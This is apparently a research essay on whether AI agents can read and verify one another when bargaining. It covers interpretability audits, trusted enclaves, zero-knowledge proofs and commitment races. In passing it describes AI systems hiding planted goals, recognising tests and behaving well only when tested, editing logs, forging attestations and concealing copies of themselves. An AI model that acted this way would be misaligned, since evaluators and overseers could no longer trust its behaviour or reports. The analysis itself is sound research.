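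Other researchers look for unusual patterns in a model's activations without asking a question. In *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026), they planted three goals in a Mistral model and a Qwen model: promoting a fictional dessert brand, defending Ptolemy's astronomy and advocating for the Flying Spaghetti Monster. They then subtracted the part of each model's activations that they could explain using a set of reference models, and searched what was left. The patterns they found were 5 to 22 times as active, on average, in texts that showed the planted goal as in control texts. Suppressing these patterns as the model wrote removed the planted behavior completely, while suppressing them only as it read the prompt had no effect.

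This is good evidence that the patterns caused the behavior. But the researchers used prompts that made the planted goals show in the answers, so anyone reading the answers would also have noticed the dessert. A bargainer needs to find the other agent's goal before that agent acts on it.

Asking the model directly is less reliable still. *Did you lie?* (2026) reports that an unmodified Llama 3.3 70B gave false confessions on four of 22 yes-or-no questions about hidden goals and training, including that it had a hidden objective. A bargainer who heard the same answer from a counterparty would learn very little. The reasoning a model writes before answering can be informative, but it isn't a reliable record of what produced the answer.

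Researchers can sometimes find a planted goal in models whose internals they can examine. The secret-word tests come closest to bargaining, because those models had learned to conceal something. A plan is much harder to recover than a word, because it may depend on the counterparty's next move and may not exist until the counterparty makes it.

### Copies and exact memories

A tester who doesn't understand an agent's internals can still run copies of it, and this is probably the clearest advantage AIs have over people. Suppose a bargainer wants to be sure that its counterparty would break an agreement less than 1% of the time. If the true rate were 1%, there would be about a 5% chance of seeing no violations in 300 independent runs. A bargainer that sees none can therefore be fairly confident that the rate is lower.

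The calculation assumes that the copy can't tell a test from a real bargain. If the copy recognises 90% of the tests and behaves well in all of those, only a tenth of the tests are informative, so the tester needs about 3,000.

Test recognition is already a practical problem. *Do models lie more to other models* reports usable results only for GPT-5, partly because GPT-5.5 and Claude 4.7 noticed too often that they were being tested. An agent may also notice a test without writing that it has. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) studies a model that does this. The researchers gave an activation oracle activations from three depths of the model and asked whether the model believed it was in an evaluation or in real use. They repeated the question with the options reversed, because an oracle may favour whichever comes last.

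The tester also needs a safe place to run a copy that may be smarter than the tester, and some assurance that the copy is genuine. A more capable tester might build a better enclosure, but the copies it has to contain may be more capable too.

Exact memory could also make AIs more transparent than people. An AI could hand over a complete log of everything it said and did, whereas a person's account of past deals is partly reconstructed. But an owner can edit a log without leaving a trace, or show only the flattering parts. Human memory is unreliable, but it is hard to alter the memories of several witnesses at once. Logs would therefore give AIs this advantage only if someone other than the owner kept them, or could tell that nothing was missing.

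### Whether detection keeps up with deception

More intelligent agents should be better at both spotting lies and telling them. Nobody has shown which skill would improve faster. Leskelä treats how much effort careful concealment takes, compared with detection, as one of the fundamental questions about commitment between AIs. She also expects agents to have different strengths and blind spots, which would let some deceive others even if detection were generally easier.

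A liar has the advantage of knowing what it is hiding, while the detector may have to check everything. But the liar's story has to fit all the evidence the detector might find, and a single contradiction can expose it. Leskelä thinks judgments of honesty would have to rely partly on evidence such as an agent's origins and small inconsistencies in its behavior.

The balance therefore probably depends on what the lie is about. A false claim about past conduct can conflict with other parties' records, delivery dates and payments, but a price limit is a single number that may appear only in the agent's instructions, so a lie about it conflicts with almost nothing. As AIs become more capable, they might get better at catching each other's lies about past conduct while remaining just as bad at learning each other's price limits.

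### Whether readable designs would win

In *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost*, a 2019 forum post, Wei Dai expects AIs to coordinate much more easily than people, for example by merging into a single agent. In the discussion of this view, Dai gives an argument that doesn't depend on any particular method of coordination. AI designers can explore far more kinds of mind than biological evolution did, and some of those minds must be much better at coordinating than people. Because coordination is a competitive advantage, designers will aim for it, and designs that have it should spread.

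Dai applies the same reasoning to the objection that an AI's goals may be impossible to separate from the rest of its network. If other AIs were nearly as intelligent and had goals that were easier to separate, Dai expects they would outcompete AIs whose goals could not be separated.

It is hard to dispute that minds of this kind are possible. It is less certain that they would outcompete others, because designers may have to give up some coordination to gain something else, such as speed. Evolution also favors organisms that benefit from cooperation without contributing to it, and a market could favor AI agents that do the same.

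An agent can be good at coordinating without being transparent in every respect. Its principal gains if conditional cooperators can predict its conduct, but loses if they learn its price limit. Competition might therefore produce agents that are transparent about whether they keep agreements but opaque about what they would accept.

A contributor to the forum discussion *The fact that AIs will be able to coordinate well* accepts that some AIs will eventually coordinate much better than people, but expects this ability to grow gradually, to differ between AIs, and not to come automatically as AIs become more capable. On this view, there could be a long period in which only a minority of AIs can read each other well.

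### Why opacity could last

Even agents that would all benefit from transparency might not achieve it. *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?* (2022), by Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni, discusses artificial general intelligences (AGIs), systems with abilities as broad as a person's. The second post in the series, *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, gives three reasons why AGIs might fight despite their potential to disclose information and make commitments.

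One reason AGIs might stay opaque to one another is competition early on, when several are developing quickly. Redesigning oneself to be readable takes time and computing power that a rival could use to get stronger. If the redesign takes six months, an AGI that starts alone may fall six months behind, so each waits for the other. They could avoid this by redesigning themselves in small steps and checking each other's progress, but only if they can already verify each step.

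Another argument is that AIs may be able to fight before they can make themselves transparent to one another. An AI might be able to carry out a devastating cyberattack years before it can examine a rival's weights or build a readable successor. Until then, it would be no better than a human government at proving its strength or intentions. But human institutions would still exist, and developers or governments could arrange inspections on the AIs' behalf.

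The last reason is a limit on computation, which more time might not remove. How hard a complex system would fight may depend on so many details that no short summary captures it. The counterparty could find out only by simulating the system in many situations, which might take more computation than the information is worth. But a bargainer seldom needs to know everything. Verifying one fact, or one simple rule that binds the other side, may be enough.

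### People and AIs compared, channel by channel

The last column of the table is speculative.

| Channel | People | Today's language-model agents | Hypothetical advanced agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offers and timing | Reveal something about limits and stubbornness | Can reveal a lot, but counterparties often make poor use of it | Better at hiding and at reading; the balance is unknown |
| Face, voice and tone | Weak evidence of lies, somewhat better evidence of character | Outputs that a principal can choose | Same as today, unless others can see the internals |
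| Unverified statements | Often honest in person | Often misleading about limits | Depends on training and incentives |
| Past record | Attached to a body, a name and witnesses | Often attached to nothing lasting | Could be complete and exact, if others can trust the log |
| Similarity to oneself | Always fairly high | Very high with the same model, but instructions differ | Anything from an exact copy to a completely alien design |
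| Inspection of the workings | Of almost no use | Can find some planted goals, given full access | Possibly very good if designers aim for it |
| Trial runs of a copy | Impossible | Cheap, but the agent may recognise the test | Cheap or costly, with the same problem |

People are fairly easy to read through most of the ordinary channels, but a counterparty can't inspect or copy them. AIs can be harder to read through the ordinary channels but far easier to read if a counterparty can inspect or copy them. Whether AIs would be more opaque than people therefore depends mainly on whether anything prevents that inspection or copying.

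### When AIs would be harder to read

Four circumstances together would remove most of the advantages that AIs have.

- **Different developers.** Neither agent can predict the other by asking what it would do itself, and neither has the other's weights to study.
- **Secret instructions.** Even a bargainer with the right model can't set up a faithful copy, because it doesn't know what to tell the copy.
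- **No shared record.** Nothing connects the agent to its earlier deals, so a good history proves nothing and a bad one disappears.
- **No trusted inspection.** The agent may offer to show its weights, instructions or logs, but the counterparty can't tell whether they are genuine or complete.

The agents could then judge each other only by their offers and words. Two people in the same position would also have a common nature, an aversion to lying to someone's face, and bodies that make them easy to find. In these circumstances, AIs would be more opaque to each other than people would be.

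Secret instructions alone wouldn't make AIs more opaque than people. A human negotiator who works for a company has a secret limit too, and nobody can copy her to find out what it is.

Inspection matters most, because a trusted inspection of the whole agent could make up for the absence of the other three. If a counterparty could examine the weights, instructions, history and surrounding software, and run the agent as often as it liked, the agent's developer and reputation would matter much less. A shared developer helps less, because it doesn't reveal the agent's bargaining limit. A shared record would make AIs about as transparent as established companies, whose partners know whether the companies keep agreements but not how much they would pay.

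All four circumstances could easily hold when two strangers' agents meet on an open market, but a company that both agents work for can avoid all four, because it can read both sets of instructions and keep the logs itself.

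## Ways for an AI to prove what it is and what it will do

A counterparty can't learn anything by inspecting an agent unless it knows that it is inspecting the right one. In an exchange quoted in the forum post *Proof of Collusion*, Nisan Stiennon describes an AI that presents a conditionally cooperative program as its own source code. The counterparty reads the program and cooperates, but the AI is running a different program and defects.

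Suppose the bicycle buyer's agent shows the seller a program that will pay whatever price they agree on. To rely on it, the seller must believe five things:

1. The code and weights on display are a complete copy of some definite program.
2. That program is the one now bargaining.
3. It will still be running when the time comes to pay.
4. It behaves as the buyer claims.
5. The buyer will not override it, for example by cancelling the payment.

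No single method establishes all five.

| Method | Genuine program | Running now | Will go on running | Behaves as claimed | No override |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attestation by secure hardware | Yes | Yes | Partly, with repeated checks | No | Partly, if only the program can sign |
| Cryptographic proof of an output | Yes | For that output | No | For that output | No |
| Inspection by a third party | Yes | With access to the machine | While inspectors stay | Partly | Partly |
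| Test runs of a copy | No | No | No | Partly | No |
| Signed mandate | No | No | No | No | Partly |
| Successor built jointly | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | Once both hand over control |

### Attestation by secure hardware

Many processors now include a trusted execution environment, or enclave. This is an isolated area that other software on the machine, including the operating system, cannot read or alter. The hardware can also attest to what is inside:

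1. The manufacturer builds a secret signing key into the chip.
2. When the enclave starts, the hardware computes a fingerprint of the software in it, a short number that would change if anyone altered a single character.
3. The counterparty sends a random number. The chip signs this number together with the fingerprint, so the owner can't reuse an old answer.
4. The counterparty checks the signature against the manufacturer's public records, and compares the fingerprint with that of the program it has examined.

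The graphics processors that run large models now have this feature too. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, measured its effect on performance on a machine with eight such processors. Running a model in an enclave reduced its output by about 1–3% when they configured the system well and by 30–40% in some standard configurations. Training slowed by 10–13%. Both authors work for a vendor, Confidential.ai, and they assumed the hardware was secure. But Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, also report a small performance loss, under 7% for a small model and close to zero for a larger one.

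A fingerprint of the weights alone would leave out the agent's instructions. *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (2025) describes Omega, a system whose attestations also cover the agent's code, any add-ons to the model, the policy it must follow, the user's input and the result.

However, a fingerprint does not hide a short secret. If the seller knows everything in the buyer's instructions except the price limit, she can compute the fingerprint for every limit from 1 to 1,000 and see which one matches. The buyer can prevent this by adding a long random string to the instructions.

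The fingerprint also describes the software only as it was at launch. The counterparty can ask for a new attestation before each offer, but the owner can still switch the machine off or run a different program on a second machine. It helps if the attested program alone controls something the deal depends on. In *InterSAGE* (2026), a protocol in which two agents attest to each other, each agent's private signing key stays in an isolated part of its machine. If the only key that can authorise the payment is kept there, the buyer can't use another program to redirect the money. The buyer could still switch the machine off, so the seller may want the money in escrow before they begin.

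#### Whom the counterparty has to trust

An attestation is only as trustworthy as the manufacturer's signature. Allen and colleagues point out that nothing in the design prevents a manufacturer and a spy agency from together issuing valid attestations for a fake enclave. The chip must also be free of serious bugs. One flaw, ÆPIC Leak, allowed attackers to steal secrets from enclaves and forge attestations using software alone.

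Physical access is probably the bigger problem for bargaining. To save time, newer server chips encrypt identical data identically, which helps an attacker who attaches a device to the machine's memory. *πCreds* (2026) notes that such an attacker can extract the attestation key, which makes the attestations worthless. Manufacturers don't claim to prevent physical attacks, and *PAL*M* (2026), a system for attesting to properties of large models, doesn't cover them either.

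That exclusion is reasonable for a hospital that rents computers from a cloud company with little to gain from breaking into them. In a bargain, the person with physical access to the machine may be the agent's owner, who has the most to gain from a forgery. The two sides could instead run their agents in a data centre that neither controls. Allen and colleagues describe recent work that ties an attestation to evidence that the machine is registered and in a secured building. The parties then have to trust whoever guards the building. Stiennon's list of requirements for a full proof includes audits of the chip factories.

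### Proofs that a model produced an output

Cryptography can remove the need to trust the hardware. A zero-knowledge proof lets someone verify that a statement is true without learning anything else. The agent's owner first publishes a commitment to the model's weights, which fixes them without disclosing them. The owner then sends each message with a proof that the committed model produces it from a given input. The counterparty can check the proof without trusting the owner or any chip manufacturer.

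The proofs still take a lot of computation for large models. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that one system, zkLLM, took 388 seconds to prove a run of Llama-2-7B, a model that is tiny by current standards. Checking the proof took 2.4 seconds. If each message needed one such proof, a twenty-message negotiation would require more than two hours of proving.

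The same paper proposes a much faster scheme that opens only the values along a path through the network. The owner commits to the whole calculation in 5.8 milliseconds, and the counterparty checks the path in about 12. But the proof grows from 183 kilobytes to about 3.4 megabytes and exposes some of the weights, and checking one path can miss a change elsewhere.

*NanoZK* (2026) shortens the wait for a proof by proving each layer of a model separately, so that many machines can work at once. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) presents a system for models as large as DeepSeek-V3 (671 billion parameters) and keeps proof size and checking time constant. This helps the party checking the proof, but the party making it still does most of the computation.

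Even if proofs took no computation to produce, they would leave gaps. An owner could run the agent a hundred times with different random choices and send only the toughest reply, with a valid proof. The parties can prevent this by taking the random choices from a public source. A proof also covers only messages the agent has already produced, so it can't show what the agent will do next. One could instead try to prove something about the program's code, but Allen and colleagues object that such a proof isn't tied to the agent the counterparty is dealing with, which is Stiennon's problem again. They add that broad properties, such as having no known vulnerabilities, are hard to put into the form these proofs require.

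Checking a calculation only when someone objects can take less computation. Allen and colleagues call this the optimistic approach. Whoever runs the program leaves a deposit and records a fingerprint of the program's state after every step. If a challenger gets a different answer, a referee compares the two records at the halfway point to find which half contains the first disagreement. The referee repeats this within that half until one step remains, which takes about 30 comparisons for a billion steps. The referee then carries out that step and penalises whoever got it wrong.

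This is harder with neural networks because two honest runs on different chips can give slightly different numbers. The challenger also needs to see the program's input, so the approach suits a program with public inputs better than an agent with a secret price limit.

### Inspectors and test runs

A counterparty can know exactly which program is running and still not know whether it keeps agreements. An inspector whom both sides trust could examine the agent and report only whether it does. The inspector would need full access to the agent, enough skill to understand the findings, and no reason to leak the buyer's price limit or the developer's weights.

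The inspector could also be a language model in an enclave, as Allen and colleagues describe. The model reads the agent's code, and the hardware signs the model's verdict together with the code's fingerprint. When the agent later attests to the same fingerprint, the counterparty knows the verdict applies to the program it is dealing with, without ever seeing the code.

Allen and colleagues leave open how reliable such an inspector would be, because someone could write code to fool it. Cryptographers have also shown that inspecting a neural network cannot always rule out hidden behavior.

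Test runs can use the same arrangement. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) describes "property cards", verifiable records of a model's performance, fairness or safety. Producing them in an enclave takes far fewer resources than using zero-knowledge proofs. An agent could present a card showing that it kept all 300 simulated agreements, and the fingerprint would show that the testers had a genuine copy. This would remove one weakness of test runs, but the agent might still recognise a test.

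### Identities and signed mandates

The seller also needs to know whom the agent represents and what it may agree to. The buyer can sign a mandate, such as "this agent may buy one bicycle for up to 100 before Friday", with a key that others can link to him. Checking the signature takes very little computation. The buyer can't easily deny afterwards that he authorised the purchase, although he may be able to revoke the mandate before the sale.

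The buyer shouldn't show this mandate to the seller, because it contains his limit. He could show it only to the payment service, which would confirm that the agreed price is within the limit. Both sides then have to trust the payment service, and the seller has to trust whoever vouches that the key belongs to the buyer.

In *InterSAGE*, an agent can also pass on part of its authority by creating child identities with limited powers. A shopping agent could appoint another agent to haggle over the bicycle without giving it access to the whole budget.

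Knowing an agent's identity doesn't show that it will behave well. Under the widely known Agent-to-Agent protocol, agents advertise their skills on Agent Cards, which Allen and colleagues call "fundamentally self-claims". Storing the cards in a public registry preserves them but doesn't make them accurate.

An agent's identity also doesn't show what it is running. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) points out that an agent can present valid credentials while running a compromised model. *AI Identity* (2026) describes CrossGuard, a system that addresses this by tying each agent's identity to its enclave. CrossGuard also lets enclaves on Intel and AMD chips attest to each other, so the two sides don't need chips from the same manufacturer.

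### A successor that both sides build

Wei Dai's example of AIs merging into a single agent suggests that two AIs could build a third agent on neutral ground, with each watching every step, and then give it control of whatever their agreement covers. Companies do something similar when they set up a joint venture with its own staff and accounts. The two AIs would have to understand the new agent's mind but not each other's, and they could design the new agent to be easy for both to understand.

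They would still have to bargain over the successor's goals, and each could misstate what it wanted. They would also need hardware that both trusted. If they trained the successor instead of writing its rules explicitly, either side might slip in training data that gave the successor a hidden loyalty.

The handover is probably the hardest part. An AI could transfer half of its resources and hide the rest, or keep a copy of itself on a machine that the other AI didn't know about. Taking turns to transfer small amounts would limit what either could lose at once, but this works only for resources that both can count.

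If one AI knew exactly how much computing power another had, it could demand that the other spend all its spare capacity on puzzles that are hard to solve but easy to check, leaving none for a secret program. But an AI with a hidden computer, or a faster way to solve the puzzles, could pass the test while still running a secret program, and an honest AI would be defenceless while it worked on the puzzles.

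### A sealed arbiter

Two bargainers can build a very small joint successor without advanced AI. Suppose a buyer will pay up to 1,000 and a seller will accept 910 or more. They agree on a short program, run it in an enclave and check the attestation. Each privately sends the program a limit. If the buyer's limit is at least as high as the seller's, the program returns the midpoint. Otherwise, it returns "no deal". It then deletes both limits. If both report their true limits, the program returns 955.

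The arbiter did what the parties agreed, but each can now work out the other's limit. The buyer can double 955 and subtract his own 1,000, which gives 910. The seller can double 955 and subtract 910, which gives 1,000. Stephenson, Miller and colleagues (2025) state in *NDAI Agreements* that in a fully secure enclave, no player learns more about another's input than the final output reveals, but here the output reveals all of it. This does no harm in the present sale, since they already have a price, but it could matter if they bargain again next month. "No deal" would have revealed only that the seller wanted more than the buyer would pay.

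Both parties also have a reason to lie. If the buyer reports 960, the price falls to 935 and he saves 20. If the seller reports 950 to an honest buyer, the price rises to 975 and she gains 20. If both lie this way, the price is 955 again, and the buyer's calculation gives him the seller's false report of 950 instead of her limit. If they exaggerate more, with the buyer reporting 930 and the seller 960, the arbiter returns "no deal" and they lose a combined gain of 90.

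This is the sealed-bid game run inside an enclave. If each limit is equally likely to be anywhere from 800 to 1,100, the linear equilibrium has this buyer report about 958 and this seller about 948. They still trade because their limits are 90 apart, and in this equilibrium a sale fails only when the gap is below 75. Attestation proves that the arbiter calculated the midpoint correctly from the numbers it received, but not that those numbers were true, so Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem applies to this arbiter as it does to their clerk.

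A different rule could remove the reason to lie. The arbiter could ignore the reports when setting the price, draw it at random between 800 and 1,100, and announce a sale only if the price is within both reported limits. A false report could then never improve the price, and could only block a profitable sale or cause one at a loss. But with limits of 910 and 1,000, the sale would go through only 30% of the time.

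The arbiter could also demand evidence for the inputs. Allen and colleagues describe privacy-preserving oracles, which let people prove a fact from a website without revealing anything else on the page. For example, someone could prove that her credit score is over 700 without showing the rest of her credit report. The seller might use an oracle to prove that another buyer has offered her 910, though that buyer could be a friend. The buyer could prove that he has 1,000 in the bank, but not that he would spend it all on this purchase.

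### Disclosure that a party can take back

An inventor who wants an investor's money has to show the invention, but the investor may then use it without paying. Stephenson and colleagues propose that both send AI agents into an enclave. The inventor's agent reveals the invention there, and the two agents negotiate a price. If both accept, the enclave releases the invention to the investor and the payment to the inventor. If either withdraws, the enclave deletes the session, including everything the investor's agent has learned, which a human investor could not forget on demand.

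Suppose the invention is worth 100 with the investor's help and 40 without it. If the investor could take the idea for free, the inventor would reveal nothing and get 40, and the investor would get nothing. In the enclave, the agents divide the extra 60 equally, so the inventor gets 70 and the investor 30. The inventor has no reason to hold anything back as long as the enclave is secure and her agent does its job.

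Stephenson and colleagues also ask how valuable a secret such hardware can protect. They divide the secret among several hardware providers, so that *k* of them must collude to recover it. Suppose each provider's breach comes to light with probability *p*, independently of the others, and detection costs each colluder a penalty *C*. They all escape with probability (1 − *p*)ᵏ, and each then gets a *k*th of the secret's value. Collusion doesn't pay as long as the secret is worth no more than

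*kC*(1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ)/(1 − *p*)ᵏ.

If *p* is 30%, a single provider can safely hold a secret worth about 0.43 times the penalty, while a secret that takes three providers to recover can be worth about 5.7 times the penalty. The estimate assumes that breaches come to light independently, which would not be true if all the providers shared a design flaw.

The inventor could instead use zero-knowledge proofs to prove selected facts about the invention. Stephenson and colleagues object that the investor may not know which facts to ask about. For example, a buyer who sees proof that something can lift 10,000 pounds on little fuel may expect a forklift and receive an elephant. Even a well-chosen fact can reveal too much, since knowing that something is possible may help a rival achieve it.

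*Conditional Recall* (Schlegel and Sun, 2025) studies the power to forget more generally and argues that bargainers could share what a deal is worth to them without affecting their reputation in later bargains. This fails if the final terms reveal the information, as the price of 955 did. The same technique might let an inspector learn only the strength of the country with a hidden weak point, if the country could prove that what it showed the inspector was real.

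These designs also require agents to disclose more when the enclave is genuine. Bottazzi and Park (2026), in *Security awareness in LLM agents*, tested this with ten language models in 2,000 runs. Each model played an inventor answering an investor's question about the invention, and a judge model scored the answers from 0 (revealed nothing) to 1 (revealed everything). The average score was 0.30 when the model was told in its instructions that there was no enclave and 0.45 when it was told there was one. Adding a successful attestation raised the average only to 0.47, while adding a failed one lowered it to 0.09.

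The averages don't show how much the models differed. A successful attestation raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's score from 0.24 to 0.64 but lowered GPT-4o's by 0.53. The attestations were simulated, and newer models may respond more sensibly. Still, a model receives an attestation result as text, and whoever controls its input could have written that text. The inventor would be safer having ordinary software check the signature and giving her agent the secret only after the check passes.

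## What follows for coordination among advanced AI systems

Advanced AI systems might all be able to verify one another's programs, or none might. Verification might also work only within certain groups, such as copies of one model, or only among AIs and not between AIs and people. Cooperation would look quite different in each of these four situations.

### If every AI can read the others

Two AIs that can read each other's programs can each make their cooperation depend on the other's, as in a program equilibrium, so they need no court to enforce their agreements. Wei Dai thinks they would go further and merge.

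*Trade or merge?* (Dai, 2008) compares AIs to two companies that want to work together. If they trade, they have to bargain and enforce contracts, and they miss some deals because each hides information from the other. A merger avoids some of these problems, but people inside the larger company may serve their own interests instead of the owners'. Two AIs could avoid that problem too, by building a third AI that pursues a weighted average of their goals and giving it everything they own. They would have to check the new AI only once, while building it. Dai thinks this is much easier than verifying which program an existing AI is running.

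The merged AI would have the same reason to merge with its neighbours, so Dai suggests that a whole society of AIs might voluntarily merge into one. AIs that can't merge could each adopt the same weighted average as their own goal, if a trusted third party checked that they had done so. This process might stop when two groups are left, because there would be no third party.

The AIs would still have to bargain over the weights. Suppose A and B together own 100 units of computing power, and each wants as much as possible for its own project. If doubling a project's share always adds the same amount of value, a successor with weights of 60% and 40% divides the power 60 to 40. But if every unit adds the same value, the successor gives all 100 units to the project with the larger weight. Each AI therefore needs to know how the other values resources before it accepts any weights.

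The economist Robin Hanson finds it implausible on its face that AIs will be vastly better at coordinating than people. He argues that many things besides values affect coordination, so agents with identical values can still coordinate badly. He also doubts that AIs would naturally merge into a single system and so escape the checks of competition. Dai replies that most real-world coordination costs seem to come from differences in values.

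In Crawford's game about taking a risk together, the players' interests didn't conflict, yet most pairs of people failed to coordinate until they could announce their plans. Agents with the same goals can evidently fail to coordinate, but talking may be enough to fix this in simple cases.

### When commitments come before reading

An agent that has already bound itself gains little from reading the other agent's commitment. In an April 2026 research agenda, the Center on Long-Term Risk describes two AIs that can each lock a successor into demanding 60% of some resource. If verification takes time, both may lock in the demand before either sees the other's commitment. They may then be unable to avoid a conflict even if they understand each other perfectly.

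Locking in a high demand can be a reasonable gamble. Suppose two AIs can each demand either 60 or 40 out of 100, and neither gets anything if both demand 60. A demand of 40 always succeeds. A demand of 60 is better on average if the probability that the other AI also demands 60 is below one third. If both demanding 60 also starts a fight in which each side loses 60, that probability must be below one sixth.

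In *The Commitment Races problem*, Kokotajlo (2019) argues that agents who care only about consequences will want to commit before others do. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver who visibly throws out the steering wheel wins, because the other then has to swerve. Being transparent helps the committed driver, whereas it hurt the party in the bicycle sale whose limit was known. Because an agent that sees another's commitment may have to give in, it may prefer to commit before it learns anything about its counterparty, which is also when it is most likely to make a mistake.

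Kokotajlo gives the example of two AIs that each resolve to punish bullies but define bullying differently. One AI, A, judges fairness by the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could get. The other, B, uses the Nash solution, which maximises the product of the two sides' gains. Suppose they share 100 hours on a computer, and B has no use for more than 50. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives A about 67 hours and B 33, which is two thirds of the most each could use. The Nash solution gives each of them 50. If A punishes anyone who leaves it less than 67 hours and B punishes anyone who leaves it less than 50, no division will satisfy both.

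An AI could instead commit to demanding 60 unless it finds that the other has made an incompatible commitment. The Center on Long-Term Risk replies that the other AI could exploit this by demanding more, so both might prefer to commit unconditionally. The 2025 forum post *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence) disputes that agents would be under so much time pressure. The pressure does depend on what agents expect, since an AI gains nothing by committing early if it expects others to resist hasty commitments even when doing so leaves them worse off. Kokotajlo isn't certain the problem is big, but thinks the stakes justify much more work on preventing it.

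### Making a clash less costly

Agents might also keep their incompatible demands and reduce the damage when those demands clash. In 2022, Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer proposed a way to do this called a safe Pareto improvement, a change in how agents bargain that leaves every party at least as well off as before, whatever strategies they would otherwise have used. The parties don't need to agree on a fair division first.

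Two AIs could agree to simulate a war if their negotiations fail, and to honour the result instead of fighting. Each would make the same demands as it would without the agreement, but failed negotiations would cause much less destruction.

An AI that expects threats could also give its successor a surrogate goal, such as caring slightly more about the safety of a worthless token than about its real goals. A blackmailer would then threaten the token, and carrying out the threat would do no real harm. This works only if the successor is as likely to give in to threats against the token as to equally credible threats against what it really values, because otherwise the blackmailer has no reason to threaten the token instead.

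#### Programs that renegotiate

*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) applies the idea to programs that can read each other. In its example, two AI assistants schedule a meeting for their principals, A and B. Slot 1 is worth 3 to A and 1 to B, slot 2 is worth 1 to A and 3 to B, and slot 3 is worth 1 to each. If the assistants choose different slots, there is no meeting and both principals get 0. This can happen even when both assistants act sensibly given their beliefs, because each may insist on its principal's favourite slot in the mistaken belief that the other will give way.

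A renegotiation program contains an ordinary program, called its default, and adds the following steps:

1. Check whether the other program also renegotiates. If it doesn't, follow the default.
2. If it does, work out what the two defaults would do against each other.
3. If that outcome is wasteful, propose a replacement that leaves neither side worse off.
4. If the other program proposes the same replacement, carry it out. Otherwise, do what the default would have done.

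If both programs replace a clash with slot 3, each principal gets 1 instead of 0. If one program doesn't renegotiate, or proposes something else, the principals get what they would have got anyway.

The programs may still disagree about the replacement. For example, A's program may propose slot 1 while B's proposes slot 2. DiGiovanni and colleagues therefore let each program announce a set of replacements it would accept. If the two sets overlap, the programs use a shared rule to pick an outcome from the overlap. The principals must use the same rule, but they have no reason to argue over which one, because they can reach the same outcomes under any rule by changing their sets.

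A principal might hesitate to accept outcomes that are good for the other side, since the other side could then hold out for them. DiGiovanni and colleagues avoid this by setting a floor for each principal, which is the least that principal gets in any efficient outcome. An outcome is efficient if no change could help one principal without hurting the other. In the scheduling example, the floor is 1 for each principal, because A gets 1 at slot 2 and B gets 1 at slot 1.

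Suppose A's program adds slot 3 to its set. B gets 1 there, which is no more than B would get by conceding slot 1, so the offer doesn't reward B for holding out. B can safely add slot 3 for the same reason. The sets then overlap, and the shared rule gives each principal at least 1.

A's set also has to depend on B's program. If A's program offered slot 3 to every counterparty, the shared rule might pick that slot even when B's program would have accepted something better for A.

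The value of this guarantee depends on the bargain. If two AIs can divide 100 however they like, an efficient split can leave either one with nothing, so the floor is 0 for each. When two demands of 60 leave both with nothing, renegotiation guarantees no improvement. If the clash would start a war in which each AI loses 60, renegotiation spares both that loss, though they may still lose the 100 they were bargaining over. DiGiovanni and colleagues also prove that players don't always have a reason to go beyond the floor.

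The result depends on several assumptions:

- Each player can read the other's program exactly and check that it renegotiates.
- The players submit their programs independently and know each other's payoffs.
- Players expect no punishment for renegotiating. A program that doesn't renegotiate treats a renegotiation program just as it would treat that program's default.
- If a player adds fallback outcomes of the kind described above, the counterparty does not withdraw outcomes it would otherwise have accepted.
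- A player who expects the same payoff with or without these additions includes them.
- If the overlap gains outcomes that both players like at least as much as the current choice, the shared rule leaves neither worse off.

The Center on Long-Term Risk, where DiGiovanni and colleagues did this work, has since questioned some of these assumptions. An agent might respond to a crude fact, such as whether its counterparty renegotiates at all, and bargain harder against those that do. The 2024 program also offers its fallback even to a counterparty that has become more aggressive, which leaves that counterparty with little to lose. The Center thinks a conditional offer would fix this but has not yet confirmed it. Its unpublished work suggests that the main argument still holds when one agent commits first, but the Center needs to check this too.

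Even a safe improvement could encourage higher demands, as insurance can encourage careless driving. A counterparty may therefore refuse to take part unless it knows that the agent has not raised its demands. The Center considers two tests. An agent passes the first if it demands the same as it would have if the counterparty had refused to take part. It passes the second if it demands the same as it would have if it had known about the refusal in advance. An agent that demands 60 from everyone passes the first test, but it fails the second if such knowledge would have lowered its demand to 50. To apply either test, the counterparty must know what the agent would have done in circumstances that never arose, which is harder than reading what it will do now.

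### If no AI can read another

AIs that are opaque to each other would face the bargaining difficulties that Fearon describes between states, and would sometimes end up in fights that both sides would have preferred to avoid. Greater intelligence might not help. Stefan Torges of the Center on Long-Term Risk argues that even a superintelligent Kennedy and a superintelligent Khrushchev could have failed to settle the Cuban Missile Crisis. AIs may start with different assumptions about their opponents, perhaps because they trained against different agents. One might then make a threat it considers credible while the other takes it for a bluff. Their assumptions could remain different because the same behavior can fit several theories about an opponent.

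Agents that know they can't read each other will probably hedge. They can exchange resources a little at a time, as two AIs might when handing over to a joint successor, or keep some in reserve. But they can't safely hand over a secret in small parts, and keeping resources in reserve is wasteful if the agents could have used them productively.

AI systems could also rely on courts, escrow services or other outside enforcers. That works for a bicycle sale, and for an AI if a court can fine its owner. But the most powerful AIs may be like Dai's last two groups, with nobody above them who can enforce an agreement.

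Making AIs slightly more credible could make this situation worse. Suppose an AI threatens to do 100 of damage unless its victim pays 10. The victim should pay if it thinks the AI is more than 10% likely to carry out the threat. Now suppose the AI promises to deliver goods worth 80 next week for 60 today. The buyer should accept only if it thinks delivery is more than 75% likely. Raising the AI's credibility from 5% to 20% would therefore make the threat work but not the promise.

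A small rise in credibility could therefore make threats more common before it makes useful agreements possible. Kokotajlo lists easier credibility as one reason threats might be more common among AGIs than among people today. The danger is greatest when an AI can do much more damage than it demands in payment, and when its victim can't credibly commit to refusing.

### If only some AIs can read each other

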